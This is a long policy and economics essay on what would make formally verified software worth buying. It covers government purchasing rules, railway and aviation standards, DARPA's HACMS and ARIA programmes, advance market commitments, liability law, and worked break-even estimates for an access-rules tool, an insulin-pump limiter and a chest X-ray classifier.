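Insurers may need years of data before they can work out how much a proof should lower a premium, but governments can act sooner. A purchasing rule raises M, the value of markets that require proof. A subsidy pays part of F, the fixed cost of the specification and proof. A liability law changes who bears the loss when a product fails. The US government tried purchasing rules for software in the 1980s and 1990s, with poor results. Less demanding rules for trains and aircraft have lasted much longer.

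### Rules that buyers could escape

According to Lipner, drafts of the Orange Book included a class called A2, which required a proof about a product's source code, but the final version only speculated about what might lie beyond A1. The Orange Book expected companies to start with an easy class such as C2 and move up as demand grew.

The Pentagon then made the book a military standard and therefore, according to the National Academies, a requirement for defence systems. In 1987 a government committee also told agencies that handled national security information to use products rated C2, a policy known as "C2 by '92". Companies responded, and had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. But after this change of emphasis nobody started a new product aimed at B2 or above, so the policy raised M only for products without proofs.

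Even C2 was expensive. The book required little documentation at that level, but the government's evaluators insisted on detailed design documents, so companies hired people to write papers their own programmers didn't use. Companies also couldn't predict what would pass. A draft of the book gave IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but the evaluators rated it C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. In 2014 the officials running the scheme's American successor decided that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost.

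The Pentagon's Ada rule is a close precedent for a government telling suppliers how to write software, though it required a programming language rather than proofs. Ada, on which SPARK is based, prevents many mistakes that C allows. From June 1991, a US law required all defence software to be written in Ada where this was cost-effective, unless an official granted an exemption.

A congressional aide told Hagerty (1992) that, according to the Pentagon, few projects had asked for a waiver from the requirement to use the Ada programming language. In *ADA AND THE MANDATE*, Hagerty called this ludicrous and said he suspected that military commands were ignoring the rule without asking for waivers. This is one man's suspicion, but a count of waiver requests couldn't have refuted it, because the count would have left out any project that didn't ask. The Pentagon dropped the requirement in April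 1997, in a memo that Garlington (1997) posted online as *Paige memo on USDoD Ada usage*.

Suppose a rule bars hospitals from using unverified dosing tools, and that an unverified tool would have been worth £10,000 more to each hospital than dosing by hand. Each hospital must now choose between the verified tool and dosing by hand, so M is £10,000. As before, the verified tool prevents a £5,000 loss and adds £1,000 in maintenance, lost performance and delay. Each hospital will therefore contribute up to £14,000 towards the £2 million cost of specification and proof, and the tool breaks even at 143 licences instead of 500. Waivers threaten the mandate because each one leaves fewer hospitals to share that cost, which raises the price for the rest.

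If the rule covers 300 hospitals and 157 get waivers, 143 customers remain. One more waiver makes the tool too expensive for all the remaining hospitals, which then have to dose by hand or ask for waivers too. In that case the rule has only caused a delay.

### Why the railway and aircraft standards lasted

EN 50128, a European standard for railway control software, sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. It highly recommends formal methods at the top two levels and recommends them at the next two. A company that omits a highly recommended technique has to justify its alternative. A successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.

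Aircraft makers use DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. It lists objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains when a company can meet an objective with a proof instead of a review or a test. The company still has to run some tests on the real processor, because the proof assumes that the hardware works. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380.

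These standards work mainly by reducing the price difference. If R is the cost of the tests and reviews that a proof replaces, then

> ΔP = (F − R)/n + c

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) point out in *The HACMS program* that DO-178 certification makes software dramatically more expensive, and that companies could redirect some of the certification effort to verification. If a regulator let the dosing tool's proof replace £800,000 of testing, the tool would break even at 300 licences even if M were zero.

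Companies don't need waivers from a standard that permits alternatives to proof. A company that finds proofs too expensive can run tests, while one like Matra can use proofs where they save money. Buyers also can't easily avoid the standard. An airline can't choose a cheaper aircraft that no regulator has approved, whereas Digital's potential customers could buy workstations instead. The goal has stayed the same too, since trains still mustn't collide, whereas the shared computers that the Orange Book's top classes were written for became less popular.

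This flexibility makes proofs harder to sell, since many companies still choose tests. The standards also fit AI badly. EN 50128 advises against using AI to correct faults at every safety level except the lowest, and neither standard was written with neural networks in mind. A guarded model is the easiest design to fit into them, because the guard is ordinary software that a company can certify in the usual way. The company would still have to show that the system is safe when the guard overrides the network.

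### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, instead paid for proofs itself. Over three 18-month phases, its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. At the start, professional hackers got six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

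Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software used memory safely, that it discarded any message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually take effect. The hackers spent another six weeks trying to break into it and failed.

The next vehicle was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The team used seL4 to divide its mission computer into two parts. One ran the verified software that communicated with the ground, and the other ran Linux and an unverified camera program. This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux part. They could wreck the camera program, but they couldn't break out of that part or disturb the flight. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team repeated the attack in the air with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference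 in how the helicopter flew.

This is impressive evidence about security, within the limits of the test. The hackers weren't allowed to touch the vehicles or attack the hardware, and the proofs couldn't stop an enemy from jamming the radio. In the last phase, the team added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. This guard would work equally well if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

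The programme lowered F for later projects by paying for tools and code that anyone can use. Fisher and colleagues also wanted military agencies to start requiring proofs when they invited bids, so that contractors would acquire the skills and then use them on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

That hasn't happened on a large scale. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a Pentagon official's draft strategy, counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's technology to military programmes. But it lists as obstacles a shortage of experts, a belief that formal methods cost too much, and the lack of any guidance that rewards their use. Shull was working on the strategy because a Senate committee had ordered the Pentagon to find a way to get DARPA's research into everyday use. Paying for F didn't create customers, because officials buying software still had no particular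 reason to ask for a proof.

Shull now proposes five levels of evidence that a contract could require:

| Level | What the contractor delivers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A description of the system's structure, extracted automatically from the system |
| 2 | A description of every valid input at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | A full specification of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats |

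This improves on a rule that only demands "formal methods", because an official can check whether each item has been delivered. But the Orange Book also had ranked levels, and most companies stopped near the lowest. Many contractors could reach level 3 by writing in Rust, without proving anything about what their programs do. If the Pentagon wants proofs, it will have to name the systems that must reach levels 4 and 5 and refuse to waive the requirement.

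DARPA is also paying to reduce other costs. Its *PROVERS* page describes a 42-month programme to build tools that let ordinary software engineers design systems for proof and spend less time repairing proofs, which would lower c as well as F. The page reports no results. *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes two-year projects, funded jointly with the armed services, on equipment already in use. These projects will measure the cost, time and expertise required, and will try to speed up the security approval that military software needs before use. If they succeed, buyers will have a better basis for estimates than lines of proof.

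### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's ARIA originally set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to show that AI could do valuable work, with mathematical guarantees, in areas such as power grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped this would win support for its gatekeeper rule, but it has since dropped that goal.

It also cancelled the next round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. Existing projects could finish, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people about using AI in drug supply chains. According to Ammann's programme page, frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. The original plan had wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

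One weakness of research subsidies is that a company can't count on a second round after spending two years on the first. ARIA may well have been right to cancel a round, since attackers were already using AI to find flaws and the programme ends in 2027. But a developer who had planned on that round still had to find other money.

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. Ammann's call for proposals sets aside about £2.5 to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams, plus £2 to £3 million for an independent team of hackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and proving a component, the hackers attack it for a week, and everyone spends the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. HACMS had allowed 18 months for each phase.

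A team that started in September 2026 could complete eight cycles by the end of November 2027. At up to £200,000 of computing per cycle, it could spend up to £1.6 million on computing, or about half of a typical grant. By contrast, nearly all of the cost of seL4 was people's time.

ARIA has chosen targets with the cost of switching in mind. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* names verified components that operators can add at the edge of an existing network, and shared software such as compilers and browsers. A power station operator can install a new firewall without replacing the station's control system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed the call as open in the autumn, with a deadline at the end of October. By early December no team could have finished more than one full cycle, so it's too soon to judge the results.

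AI companies now write many proofs at their own expense, so public grants for writing proofs may soon pay for work that would have happened anyway. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Public money seems better spent on writing specifications, testing products with independent attacks, and getting hospitals or power companies to install them, because these tasks still need people.

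### Promising to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet

Unlike a grant, which pays for effort, an advance market commitment pays for a finished product. Sponsors promise to buy the product, or to add money to each sale, if somebody makes it. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Drug companies could sell these vaccines in rich countries but had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries that might not be able to pay.

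In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidize pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A company that joined had to supply those countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and received an extra $3.50 for some of its early doses. GSK and Pfizer signed the first agreements in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020. By the end of that year the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children.

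Critics objected that the first two vaccines were almost ready when the scheme began. On this view, the money bought factories and lower prices, and the scheme gives little evidence that a promise can lead to a new invention. Médecins Sans Frontières also thought that GSK and Pfizer received too much. A commitment for verified guards and cryptography would be similar, because people already know how to verify them, but one for a verified cancer classifier would depend on research that might never succeed.

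Suppose 250 hospitals want the dosing tool and, after maintenance and other costs, each contributes £4,000 towards specification and proof, or £1 million in total. Sponsors could cover the missing £1 million by promising another £4,000 per sale.

If the developer has only a 50% chance of success, it needs to earn £4 million when it succeeds. Sponsors then have to promise £3 million, which they have a 50% chance of paying. Their average cost is £1.5 million, the same as the upfront grant the developer would need. The advantage of the promise is that a developer who privately knows its idea is poor won't sign up. But a small company has to borrow until sales begin, and it may be unable to.

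Sponsors would also have to define what counts as delivery. The vaccine scheme shows what a definition needs to include:

| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Verified dosing tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required result | Covers strains behind at least 60% of serious disease in the region, including three named strains | Never gives a dose outside the limits in a published specification |
| Evidence | Trials, reviewed by independent experts | A proof that two different checkers accept, a short list of permitted assumptions, and an attack by independent hackers |
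| Protection against a useless product | Countries have to request the vaccine and pay part of the price | Hospitals have to pay part of the price, and the tool may block at most 1% of good doses |
| Later supply | Ten years at a capped price | Five years of updates at a capped price, each with a valid proof |

The limit on blocked doses is essential because a program that always gives a dose of zero would otherwise qualify for payment. Sponsors should also publish the specification before anyone starts work, and someone other than the seller should write it. The specification is harder to write than the vaccine's requirements, because doctors could count the infections each strain caused, whereas a list of safe dosing rules may have gaps that nobody notices. As a compromise based on ARIA's cycles, sponsors could pay part of the money when the proof passes and the rest after hackers and hospitals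 have used the tool for a year without finding a dangerous omission.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

In the dosing example, hospitals bear only half of the loss from errors. A liability law can move some of the other half onto the seller. If l is the share of the total loss that moves, the unverified rival has to add l × E to its price, while the verified tool adds less because it prevents a share k of the loss. The price difference becomes

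> ΔP = F/n + c − l × k × E

If patients and their insurers recovered all of their half from sellers, the price difference would fall by £5,000 and the tool would break even at 223 licences. If they recovered only a fifth of it, because many injured people never find out what went wrong or never sue, the tool would break even at 400 licences.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by that date. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI and cloud programs. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume one if a defect seems likely but the product is too complicated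 for the injured person to prove it, although the maker can then offer evidence against this. People can claim for injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but a hospital can't use the directive to recover its business losses.

A proof would help a defendant only on the point it covers. If a patient claims that the tool ordered 80 milligrams, the maker can show that its software never orders more than 50 and suggest that the court look at the pump or the nurse's instructions. If the tool gave 50 milligrams to a child who needed 30, the proof does not help the maker.

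A proof could even hurt the maker. The court can consider how a company presents its product, so advertising "mathematically proven" dosing may raise the level of safety that patients are entitled to expect. The proof's list of assumptions would also show the patient's lawyer which dangers the company knew about and left out. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from nuclear energy, aviation and other industries that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure. That seems right for a company that acted on the dangers it recorded.

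The directive may put more pressure on the maker of the unverified rival. In most member states, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An attempt to prove the original dosing program correct would have exposed the "not a number" bug. As AI makes such attempts cheap, the maker of an unverified tool will find it harder to argue that nobody could have discovered such a bug. No court has yet ruled on that argument under the new directive.

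From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires sellers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, including security updates over a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties raise the rival's running costs if it has more flaws to report and repair, which narrows the price difference. The act doesn't require proofs, and companies will mostly show compliance through technical standards, so Andronick's efforts to get verification into the draft standard for operating systems could matter a great deal. The act exempts medical devices, which have their own rules, so it would affect a verified firewall but probably not the dosing tool.

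American courts often use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. At 500 licences, the dosing tool's proof costs each hospital £5,000, including its side effects, and prevents £10,000 of harm. The hospital only just breaks even because it counts half of that harm, but a court would count all of it and could find the unverified rival's maker negligent. However, Fisher and colleagues observe that society has traditionally not held software developers responsible for flaws in their software. They think verification could become a very good investment in industries where that changed.

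Several American proposals would change AI developers' liability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A guard that prevents such an action would save the developer money, but if one happened despite a proof, the proof might not be a defence. A bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would treat AI systems as products that people can sue over.

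The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has written a model bill for US states that would make developers of frontier models pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim can't show negligence or a defect. Under another of its model bills, courts would judge whether a model was defective by considering human control, safety and security protocols, and rigorous testing before release. A verified guard could count as a control mechanism, but the summary of the bill doesn't mention proofs. This second bill would also cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its business customers, so a powerful seller couldn't use one to pass the loss back to the hospital.

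Other laws could reduce the value of a proof. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that can get protection by publishing documents has less reason to pay for a proof. A compensation fund could have the same effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) distinguishes quick relief for victims from deterrence through blame. A fund that charges every company the same fee helps victims but doesn't reward the company with the safer product.

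Liability also fails if the seller can't pay. A start-up with £100,000 in the bank can lose no more than that, however many patients it harms, so it may leave most of the expected loss out of its price. Compulsory insurance would solve this only if insurers charged less for verified tools.

### Objections to requiring proofs

Most proposals for rules and grants come from people who fund or build verified software. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) urges the armed services to apply formal methods to old and new systems and says that "nothing works better" for protecting them from hackers. Shull reports that every chief technology officer who took part in the Pentagon's discussions supported stronger standards. A company that has already invested in security benefits when its rivals have to do the same. That interest doesn't make the proponents wrong, but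 officials should give more weight to the results of DARPA's trials than to the proponents' enthusiasm.

A rule requiring proofs could lead companies to prove trivial properties just to comply. AI makes this more likely than it was in the 1980s, because an agent can now prove something trivial about a product for a few pounds. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), whose authors work for a company that sells verification, argues that now that proofs are cheap, the difficulty lies in specifications, models and assumptions. A law that required only that dosing software be "formally verified" would accept the program that always returns zero. A regulator can publish the specification itself, as in the market commitment above, but it then needs doctors and pharmacists to maintain the specification, and any gap will appear in every product.

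A fixed cost would hurt small companies most. A cost of £2 million comes to £400 per customer for a company with 5,000 customers and £40,000 per customer for one with 50. If AI cuts the cost tenfold, the large company's advantage shrinks from £39,600 per customer to £3,960, which may still be enough to keep a newcomer out. Shared components help more, because a newcomer doesn't have to start from nothing. Work on ARIA's tools is open source or permissively licensed by default, and the HACMS quadcopter code is free. A government that requires proofs could pay for one open guard that every company may use.

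A mandate can also harm people by keeping a useful product off the market. Suppose that, compared with dosing by hand, an unverified tool would save each hospital and its patients B pounds a year. The proof prevents £10,000 of harm over the five-year licence. If the rule delays the tool by 18 months, it does more good than harm only when

> 1.5 × B < 10,000

so B has to be below about £6,700. With a delay of 102 days, the limit rises to about £36,000. A rule made when proofs took years might have cost lives, and the same rule could be reasonable now. An official can reduce the risk further by letting hospitals use an unverified tool under supervision until a verified one arrives, provided that the permission has a fixed end date.

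A purchasing rule binds only the country that makes it, so a seller can ignore it and sell an unverified tool elsewhere. Sellers that comply may have to pay for more than one evaluation. Only American companies could submit products for Orange Book evaluations, so other countries created their own schemes, and companies that sold abroad had to pay twice. Governments agreed on an international replacement, the Common Criteria, only in the late 1990s. Liability reaches further, because under the EU directive an injured patient can sue the importer if the maker is outside the EU.

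Machine-checked proofs should be easier to use across borders than the Orange Book's paperwork was, because a foreign regulator can rerun the checker. But Ammann warns that a proof has value only where other organisations are prepared to rely on it. Those organisations also need to know that the proof applies to the product they're buying, and they have to agree with its specification. If German and British hospitals use different dosing rules, the maker will have to specify and prove some of the tool again for each country, even if every regulator trusts the same checker.

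## A worked comparison for three tools

The three tools compared here are closer to real products than the invented dosing tool in the earlier examples. Each competes with an unverified product that does the same job. The comparison uses published figures for losses and sales where they exist. All figures are in dollars because most of the published losses are American.

Rearranging the break-even condition gives the number of units a seller needs:

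> n = (F + U) / (A + M − c − Q − D)

F is the cost of specification and proof. U is the cost of keeping the seller's own proofs up to date for five years, which is about the same for ten customers as for ten thousand. The bottom line gives each buyer's gain before the fixed costs F and U, which is the loss avoided (A) plus market access (M), minus extra running costs (c), lost performance (Q) and delay (D). If this gain is zero or negative, no number of sales can cover F and U. All three buyers are choosing their first tool of this kind, so they have no switching costs.

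To make comparison easier, each tool has the same assumed fixed costs: $400,000 for specification, $1.6 million for proof and $1 million for upkeep, with four fifths of the upkeep going to proof repair. The assumed cost of an engineer is $220,000 a year, or $1,000 per working day. The seL4 team's figure was $140,000 a year, but it is over a decade old. At the assumed rate, the $2 million for specification and proof pays for about nine person-years.

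A $2 million cost adds $20 per unit when spread over 100,000 units and $2,000 when spread over 1,000. Upkeep raises these figures to $30 and $3,000.

### Access rules for a cloud service

The first seller offers an AI tool that turns a company's written requirements into access rules, which determine who may see or change what in an online service. The unverified rival uses the same model to write the rules directly and then tests them. The verified version is a checked-output tool like the one in *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026).

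AutoCedar builds a target before the model writes any rules. The target contains "floors", which are requests the rules must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what they may allow. A person or another model approves each small piece of the target. A checker then compares the finished rules with the target for every possible request. In one of the paper's examples, a musician shares an unreleased album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. If someone deletes the embargo rule, the checker produces a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

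The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language, so the seller doesn't have to pay for Cedar's proofs. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's developers proved properties of a model written in Lean but wrote the production version in Rust, because few programmers know Lean and it lacks useful libraries. They use random tests to check that the two behave the same way, but nobody has proved that they do, so the seller still has to trust that they match. Speed shouldn't be a problem, since *Cedar* (2024) reports that the language performs far better than two open-source rivals.

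Once a target exists, writing rules that meet it costs less than five cents on average. People spend their time approving the target. Each customer has different rules, so this work is part of c, and the seller can't spread its cost over more sales.

Vatsa and colleagues also tested both approaches on 200 tasks with known correct answers. The model alone got 68 wrong. AutoCedar delivered rules for 197 tasks. For 19 of these, the rules passed every check but were still wrong because the target was wrong or incomplete. AutoCedar delivered 72% fewer wrong rules than the model alone, so 72% is a reasonable estimate of k, the share of the loss prevented. Some of the improvement may come from the review rather than the proof, and a rival could copy the review.

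The average data breach costs an American organisation about $11.5 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). IBM (2026), which published the underlying study, puts the worldwide average at $4.99 million. These averages cover only organisations that had a breach, so a buyer's expected loss is the average multiplied by the chance of a breach. Suppose wrongly written rules cause a breach in 0.1% of services each year. At the American average, the expected loss over five years is $57,500 per service, and the tool prevents $41,400 of it.

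| Term | Figure per customer, unless stated | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and proof | $2 million in total | Assumed |
| Proof upkeep | $1 million in total | Assumed |
| Units sold | 1,000 customers | Assumed |
| Reviewing the target | $15,000 | Assumed: 15 days over five years |
| Performance lost | $300 | Failure rate from Vatsa and colleagues; 20 sets of rules and a day's work per failure assumed |
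| Delay | $1,100 | Assumed |
| Loss avoided | $41,400 | Breach cost from Claims Journal and share prevented from Vatsa and colleagues; chance of a breach assumed |
| Who bears it | The cloud service; its users lose a quarter as much again | Assumed |
| Market access | $0 | Assumed |

Each customer gains $25,000 before the fixed costs, so the tool breaks even at 120 customers. The chance of a breach is the least certain input. If it is half as large, the tool needs 698 customers to break even, and if it is below about 0.04% a year, the tool never does. The proof also can't help where nobody wrote a rule. Claims Journal reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI, and many of them may have needed basic controls more than a proof.

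A company that built its own engine would pay much more. Chakarov and colleagues don't say how many people worked on Amazon's authorization engine. If ten worked on it for four years, the labour would cost $8.8 million at the rate assumed here, and the break-even point would rise to 392 customers. At first, most changes to the code or tools at Amazon also broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days.

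Amazon's specification contained mistakes too. The team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, but the old engine used them, so the two engines sometimes made different decisions. Comparing them on real requests exposed seven such mismatches, all caused by errors in the specification. AutoCedar's 19 errors are the same kind of problem, and making proofs easier to produce won't fix the errors in either specification.

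### An insulin pump with a dose limiter

The next product is an insulin pump in which a neural network predicts the patient's blood sugar and proposes a dose. A verified limiter blocks any dose above a maximum. The rival pump has the same network and a limiter that its maker has tested but not proved correct.

Insulet's Omnipod 5, an automated insulin pump controlled from a phone, gives realistic figures for sales and faults. In 2023 its Android app ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. A user who typed ".2" could get 2 units of insulin instead of 0.2, and ".20" could become 20. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* lists 28,919 devices in the United States, two injuries and no deaths. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes a fault in the iPhone app that could duplicate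 a single digit, turning 5 into 55. It affected 174,013 units.

A limiter would have stopped only some of these overdoses. With a limit of 10 units, it would block a dose of 20 but allow a dose of 2, which is normal for many people. A limit based on the patient's meal and current blood sugar would catch more mistakes, but the iPhone fault could also corrupt the settings used to calculate that limit. The developer could instead prove that the pump always receives the number the user typed. That would rule out both faults, but it would require a separate theorem about another part of the software.

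The most harmful recent faults were in hardware. In 2026 Insulet recalled pods with torn tubing, which could deliver too little insulin. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*, the company had reported 476 serious injuries by 17 April. A later FDA notice with the same title lists 24 more from another pod recall. Of the 502 injuries in the notices that give a number, only two came from software. In *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, Ferguson and Lin (2024) also found that most events in older US reports on automated insulin systems involved defective casings that stopped delivery.

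Clinical trials are too small to show how much harm overdoses cause. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* counts 19 cases of severe low blood sugar among 841 young people. Its estimate of the effect of automated systems ranges from about a third fewer cases to more than four times as many.

The avoided loss therefore has to be estimated from the recall and several guesses. Two injuries among 28,919 devices is about 7 per 100,000. Suppose the true number is ten times higher, because people don't report every overdose, and each injury costs $50,000. One such fault then costs about $35 per device. The two software recalls came 22 months apart, so suppose a pump has two and a half of these faults in five years and the limiter stops half of the overdoses. The preventable loss is then about $43 per device, which rounds to $40.

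| Term | Figure per device, unless stated | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and proof | $2 million in total | Assumed |
| Proof upkeep | $1 million in total | Assumed |
| Units sold | 174,013 | 2025 recall, from FDA |
| Extra running cost | $3 | Assumed |
| Performance lost | $5 | Assumed: one good dose wrongly blocked each year, at $1 |
| Delay | $0 | Assumed: the proof runs alongside other tests |
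| Loss avoided | $20 | Reported injuries and devices from FDA; everything else assumed |
| Who bears it | Health insurer $20, patient another $20 | Assumed |
| Market access | $0 | Assumed |

The health insurer, as the buyer, gains $12 per device before fixed costs, so the limiter breaks even at 250,000 devices. That is more than the number in the 2025 recall, though the recall leaves out Android users and other countries. If the injury reports were complete, the insurer would avoid only about $2 in losses per device, less than the $8 of other costs, and the limiter would never pay for itself. Finding out how many overdoses go unreported would improve this estimate more than a better forecast of the proof's cost.

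At this scale, delay can easily cost more than proof. Insulet spent $88.1 million on research and development in the second quarter (Insulet, 2026), so $2 million is about two days' spending. Its gross profit was about $6.2 million a day. If the proof delayed a new version by 102 days and that delay reduced sales by 1%, the company would lose $6.3 million in gross profit, twice the combined cost of proof and upkeep. That loss would raise the break-even point to 775,000 devices. A company like this should start the proof early or release the limiter in a later update.

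### A chest X-ray classifier

The remaining tool looks for disease in chest X-rays and comes with a proof that small changes to the pixels won't alter its answer. Its rival is an ordinary classifier. Exact verifiers struggle with large networks, but *randomized smoothing* works with a network of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes how it adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label the network chooses most often. If the network gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

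> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies the same method to software that outlines structures in medical images.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same label. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, would alter each pixel by 0.0026, which is less than the step between adjacent shades in an ordinary digital image with 256 shades of grey. The software can test only a finite number of copies, so it has to estimate p, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

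Radiologists complain about a different kind of error. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three AI products on X-rays from lung cancer screening. All three detected more suspected cancers than the human first readers, but they did worse as the cancers became harder to see. They also raised 0.081, 0.065 and 0.147 false alarms per X-ray, compared with 0.002 for the human readers. *Navigating the Spectrum* found that AI alone reported 1.7 times as many abnormalities as radiologists using it. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan or, in the worst case, a chest tube.

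Assume that each hospital examines 50,000 X-rays over five years, and that the unverified classifier's mistakes cost $500,000 in total. The proof would prevent only mistakes caused by tiny changes to the pixels. Suppose those mistakes account for 0.1% of that cost.

| Term | Figure per hospital, unless stated | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and proof | $2 million in total | Assumed |
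| Proof upkeep | $1 million in total | Assumed |
| Units sold | 1,000 hospitals | Assumed |
| Extra computing | $1,000 | Assumed |
| Performance lost | $25,000 | Assumed: one extra false alarm per 100 X-rays, at $50 |
| Delay | $1,000 | Assumed |
| Loss avoided | $250 | Assumed: half of $500 |
| Who bears it | Hospital half, patients and their insurers half | Assumed |
| Market access | $0 | Assumed |

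The hospital would lose $26,750 even if the proofs were free. Even with no extra computing cost or delay, it would lose money if the certified classifier raised more than five extra false alarms in 50,000 X-rays. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the certified network in the earlier comparison made about one extra mistake per 500 images. At that rate, it would make about 100 extra mistakes in 50,000 X-rays.

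Choosing a better unverified product would help the hospital far more. At the rates in the screening study, the best of the three products would raise 3,250 false alarms and the worst 7,350. At $50 per false alarm, the difference is $205,000.

These dollar figures are rough, but the problem doesn't depend on them. The buyer needs a correct diagnosis, but the theorem only proves stability. A program that labels every X-ray "normal" gives the same answer however the pixels change, so proving it stable is trivial. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 346 emergency patients, four of whom had air trapped around a lung. The program would have been correct for 98.8% of these patients but missed all four with trapped air. Real AI found three of them. For the one it missed, a stability certificate would only have shown that small changes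 to the image couldn't correct the mistake.

The developer can't prove that the network reads X-rays correctly either, because a correct reading is as hard to specify as a correct label for a mole. Radiologists disagree on 1–3% of X-rays in studies that resemble everyday practice, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*. A developer who wants to sell a proof to hospitals would do better to verify the ordinary software around the network, for example by proving that every suspicious image reaches a radiologist and that no result goes to the wrong patient.

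### Cheaper proofs and a change in liability

If proof labour becomes ten times cheaper and specification work stays the same, each tool's fixed costs fall from $3 million to $840,000. A liability law that makes sellers pay for third parties' losses lowers the verified tool's price relative to its unverified competitor's by $10,350 per customer for the access rules, $20 per pump and $250 per hospital.

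| Tool | Units to break even | With cheaper proof labour | With liability moved to the seller | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access rules | 120 | 34 | 85 | 24 |
| Insulin limiter | 250,000 | 70,000 | 93,750 | 26,250 |
| X-ray classifier | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The insulin limiter benefits most, because either change is enough to make it succeed at 174,013 devices, where it fails under the original assumptions. The access-control tool would already succeed with 1,000 customers, so its seller should worry more about whether customers will spend 15 days checking their rules. Liability could make things worse for the classifier, because its extra false alarms also harm patients and the law would make its seller pay for that harm.

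### How to check a new case

People often start with the cost of the proof, but other checks are quicker and can rule out a product at any price. A sensible order is:

1. Write down exactly what has been proved, and compare it with what the buyer needs. The X-ray classifier fails here.
2. List the assumptions behind the proof and find out who has checked them.
3. Choose the best unverified rival the buyer could actually get, including its usual tests.
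4. Estimate the loss that the proved property would prevent, then count only the part that falls on the buyer.
5. Subtract the cost per unit of running the tool, lost performance and delay. If nothing is left, stop.
6. Add up specification, proof and upkeep, divide by what is left, and compare the result with likely sales.
7. Change the least certain figure by a factor of two or more and see whether the answer changes.

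Software can help with the first two checks. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that traces which assumptions each proof uses. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n and is specified to return n(n + 1)/2. For n = −5, the program returns 0 but the formula gives 10. The verifier accepts the program only because a line in the code adds the assumption that n isn't negative, and the tool exposes that line. The tool also measures how much of the program the specification constrains. This can reveal a specification that leaves too much out, but not one with a wrong number, such as a dose limit of 500 instead of 50.

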